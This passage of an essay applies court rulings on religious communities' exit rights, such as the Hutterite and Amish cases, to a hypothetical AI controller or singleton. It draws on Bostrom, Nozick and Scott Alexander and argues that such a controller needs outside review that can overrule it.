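An AI controller is a hypothetical AI system with the authority to set and enforce rules for all communities. The most powerful version would be what Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form.

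A singleton could leave people to run most of their own lives. Bostrom imagines a machine that only enforces certain background conditions and that hardly anyone notices from day to day, while the people under it pursue very different aims. The court rulings are most relevant to this kind of authority, because judges also leave most of a community's life alone and intervene at a few points.

Robert Nozick described a similar arrangement, without AI, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People in his "framework for utopia" form whatever communities they like, including very strict ones. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles conflicts between them and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick recognised that this right raises the questions in *Hofer* and *Lowen*. He asked what people may take with them, and whether they owe anything to a community that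 paid for their education on the understanding that they would use it there. He also thought that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, even if their community does not want them to know. He left these questions unsettled and predicted that the principles would be complicated.

Nozick accepted that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is a better answer than telling a settled member to leave. He suggested that before joining, people could insist on compensation if the community later changed its character, and could use the money to move away. This would not help Anna, who was born on the colony. Even if she had such an agreement, the colony would owe her nothing because it has not changed.

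Scott Alexander's blog essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) goes further. In its imaginary archipelago, each island community lives by its own charter under a united government called UniGov. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket, and UniGov destroys any community that tries to hold someone by force. Because children may not know that they can leave, UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities and how to reach them. People with nowhere particular to go can live in the capital, which accepts everyone.

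None of the seven courts ordered anything as intrusive as a compulsory class on how to leave one's community. Such a class threatens a family's faith more directly than the Maryland picture books did, so it would be hard to reconcile with *Mahmoud*. It is also in tension with another of Alexander's rules, which lets each community decide how much outside information it receives. He makes the exception because the right to leave is of little use to a child who has never heard of it.

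Anna would learn about nursing from the class and reach the capital with the ticket, but she would arrive without money or a diploma, and possibly in debt. Alexander worries about people who benefit from an expensive education and then move somewhere with lower taxes, and he suggests charging them extra tax. The colony paid for Anna's eight years of school, but she then worked for it for about five years without pay, so it is not obvious whether she owes the colony or the colony owes her.

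Alexander doubts that exit rights would do much in practice. Americans can move to another state or try to move to Canada, but few move for political reasons, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them in place. Members of a Hutterite colony have no property of their own, but if they leave, they lose their home, their work and daily contact with everyone they know.

*Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, an undated post on a libertarian blog, proposes lawsuits instead of compulsory lessons. Adults who had not received a minimally adequate education as children could sue their parents or the community's leaders for damages. The post argues that education laws would rarely be necessary, since a community has to trade with outsiders and will therefore teach its children something useful. It also warns that a uniform standard would not suit every community and that the state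 could use it to impose its own opinions.

The Tash are a counterexample to the argument about trade. Their community lasted for decades while many boys learned very little mathematics and no French. A lawsuit would also come too late for Anna, as it did for Lowen. Her parents own nothing, so she would have to sue the colony. That might persuade it to teach the next generation better, but she would be well into her twenties before she received any money. The warning about uniform standards is more convincing, and it applies even more strongly to a single authority that sets the standard for everyone.

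Recent writing on advanced AI has returned to the question of how different ways of life could coexist. In Forethought's essay *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill complains that almost nobody has described a good society after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. He does not want to fix an ideal society in advance. In the newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he gives the example of a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate how to live.

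None of these works uses the seven rulings. Applying the rulings to an AI controller is an extrapolation that neither the judges nor these writers have endorsed.

### What a controller could do that a court cannot

Courts act only when someone complains, and a fifteen-year-old on a colony is unlikely to do so. A controller could interview every child. Douglas thought this practical for the Amish in 1972, because a survey had found only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin. He added that judges in custody cases regularly listen to much younger children. In one Texas case, a higher court held that a judge was wrong to refuse to hear an eight-year-old.

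If every child had a private interview at the same age, the interview would not reveal who had complained. Parents would still find out when their daughter started high school. A controller could partly avoid this by requiring everyone to take some basic lessons, so that attending them would not count as disloyalty.

The interviews might be unreliable, though. Frieda Yoder may have said what her minister expected, and a child questioned by an AI controller, the most powerful authority in the world, may try just as hard to please it. Burger also pointed out that parents of other faiths don't usually consult a fourteen-year-old before choosing a church school. A controller that questioned only children in strict communities would be holding their parents to a standard that other parents don't have to meet.

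Judges also depend on the evidence the parties bring them. A controller could follow people who left school at fourteen, including those who stayed in their communities, and ask members in confidence whether the fear of shunning keeps them there. Nozick suggested that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from the results. A controller could compare communities with and without a plan like Pennsylvania's. With good data, fewer cases would be decided by who had the burden of proof.

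But much of the relevant evidence is in people's homes and in what they tell their clergy. A court knows only what people tell it, so most families never have to explain themselves to a judge. A controller that monitored every household to learn whether mothers felt free to call their sons could do more harm to religious life than shunning does. The controller would need limits on what it may find out as well as on what it may order.

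Paying people who leave would be simpler for a controller. If it gave each of them $25,000 out of general taxation, the colony would keep its land, and nobody would have a reason to hurry to leave before the money ran out. Anna could live on the grant for a while as she trained. But expulsion would become easier to justify. A colony that could send a troublesome member away at public expense would have less reason to seek reconciliation, so the hearing that *Lakeside* requires would still be necessary.

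### No appeal and nowhere else to go

The chance to reverse a ruling mattered in most of these disputes, since a higher court reversed an earlier decision in five of the seven. If the first rulings had been final, the Amish fathers would have paid their fines, and the Tennessee children would have had their opt-out but the Maryland children would not. Hofer would have lost his home in 1989, and Norway would have kept its money. Not everyone will think every reversal was an improvement. Appeals courts make mistakes too, and in *Mahmoud* the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the distinction the appeals court had relied on in *Mozert*.

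A controller might apply its rules more consistently than courts do and still be wrong every time. Nozick acknowledged that it is a difficult and important problem to control a central authority strong enough to do its job, but said he had nothing special to add to existing work on federations and the separation of powers.

The Canadian cases suggest that review would be most necessary for an AI controller's own orders. Judicial review is about "the legality of state decision making", according to a passage from *Wall* quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *SCC says courts can't decide procedural fairness of religious organizations*, and a controller would be using the state's kind of power. Natural justice also requires an unbiased decision-maker. A controller that heard complaints against its own orders could not be one, so some other body would have to be able to overrule it. The AI system would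 then no longer be the highest authority by itself, but this is compatible with Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which allows its inhabitants or their representatives to decide what it does.

Courts can also assume that a religious community has somewhere else to go. Burger did not think this excused Wisconsin. He wrote in a footnote that the First Amendment's religion clauses were meant to prevent evils such as the forced migration of religious minorities, and that a court could not ignore the danger to the Amish by assuming they would find a more tolerant state or country. Still, migration was a real safeguard, and Adin Yutzy and most Hutterites had used it.

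Bostrom lists emigration among the things that limit the damage when a single state goes wrong, along with competition from other states and the example of more successful ones. None of these would work against a bad singleton, which might also be able to prevent any challenge to its rule indefinitely. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies to reduce this danger.

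A controller could therefore help Anna leave her colony, but both she and the colony would have no way to leave the controller's jurisdiction. UniGov governs even the capital in Alexander's archipelago, so moving there is no escape from it. A mistaken rule about schooling would apply to the Amish of Wisconsin, Iowa and Missouri at the same time, and no community elsewhere would be free to show that another rule worked better.

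This is a reason for a controller to prefer rules that it can later undo. It could repeal a requirement to give notice before an expulsion with little lasting damage. If compulsory high school destroyed the Amish church, as Hostetler predicted in 1969, no later correction would bring it back. But a child can't easily recover ten years of missed education either, so leaving a community alone is not always the cautious choice.
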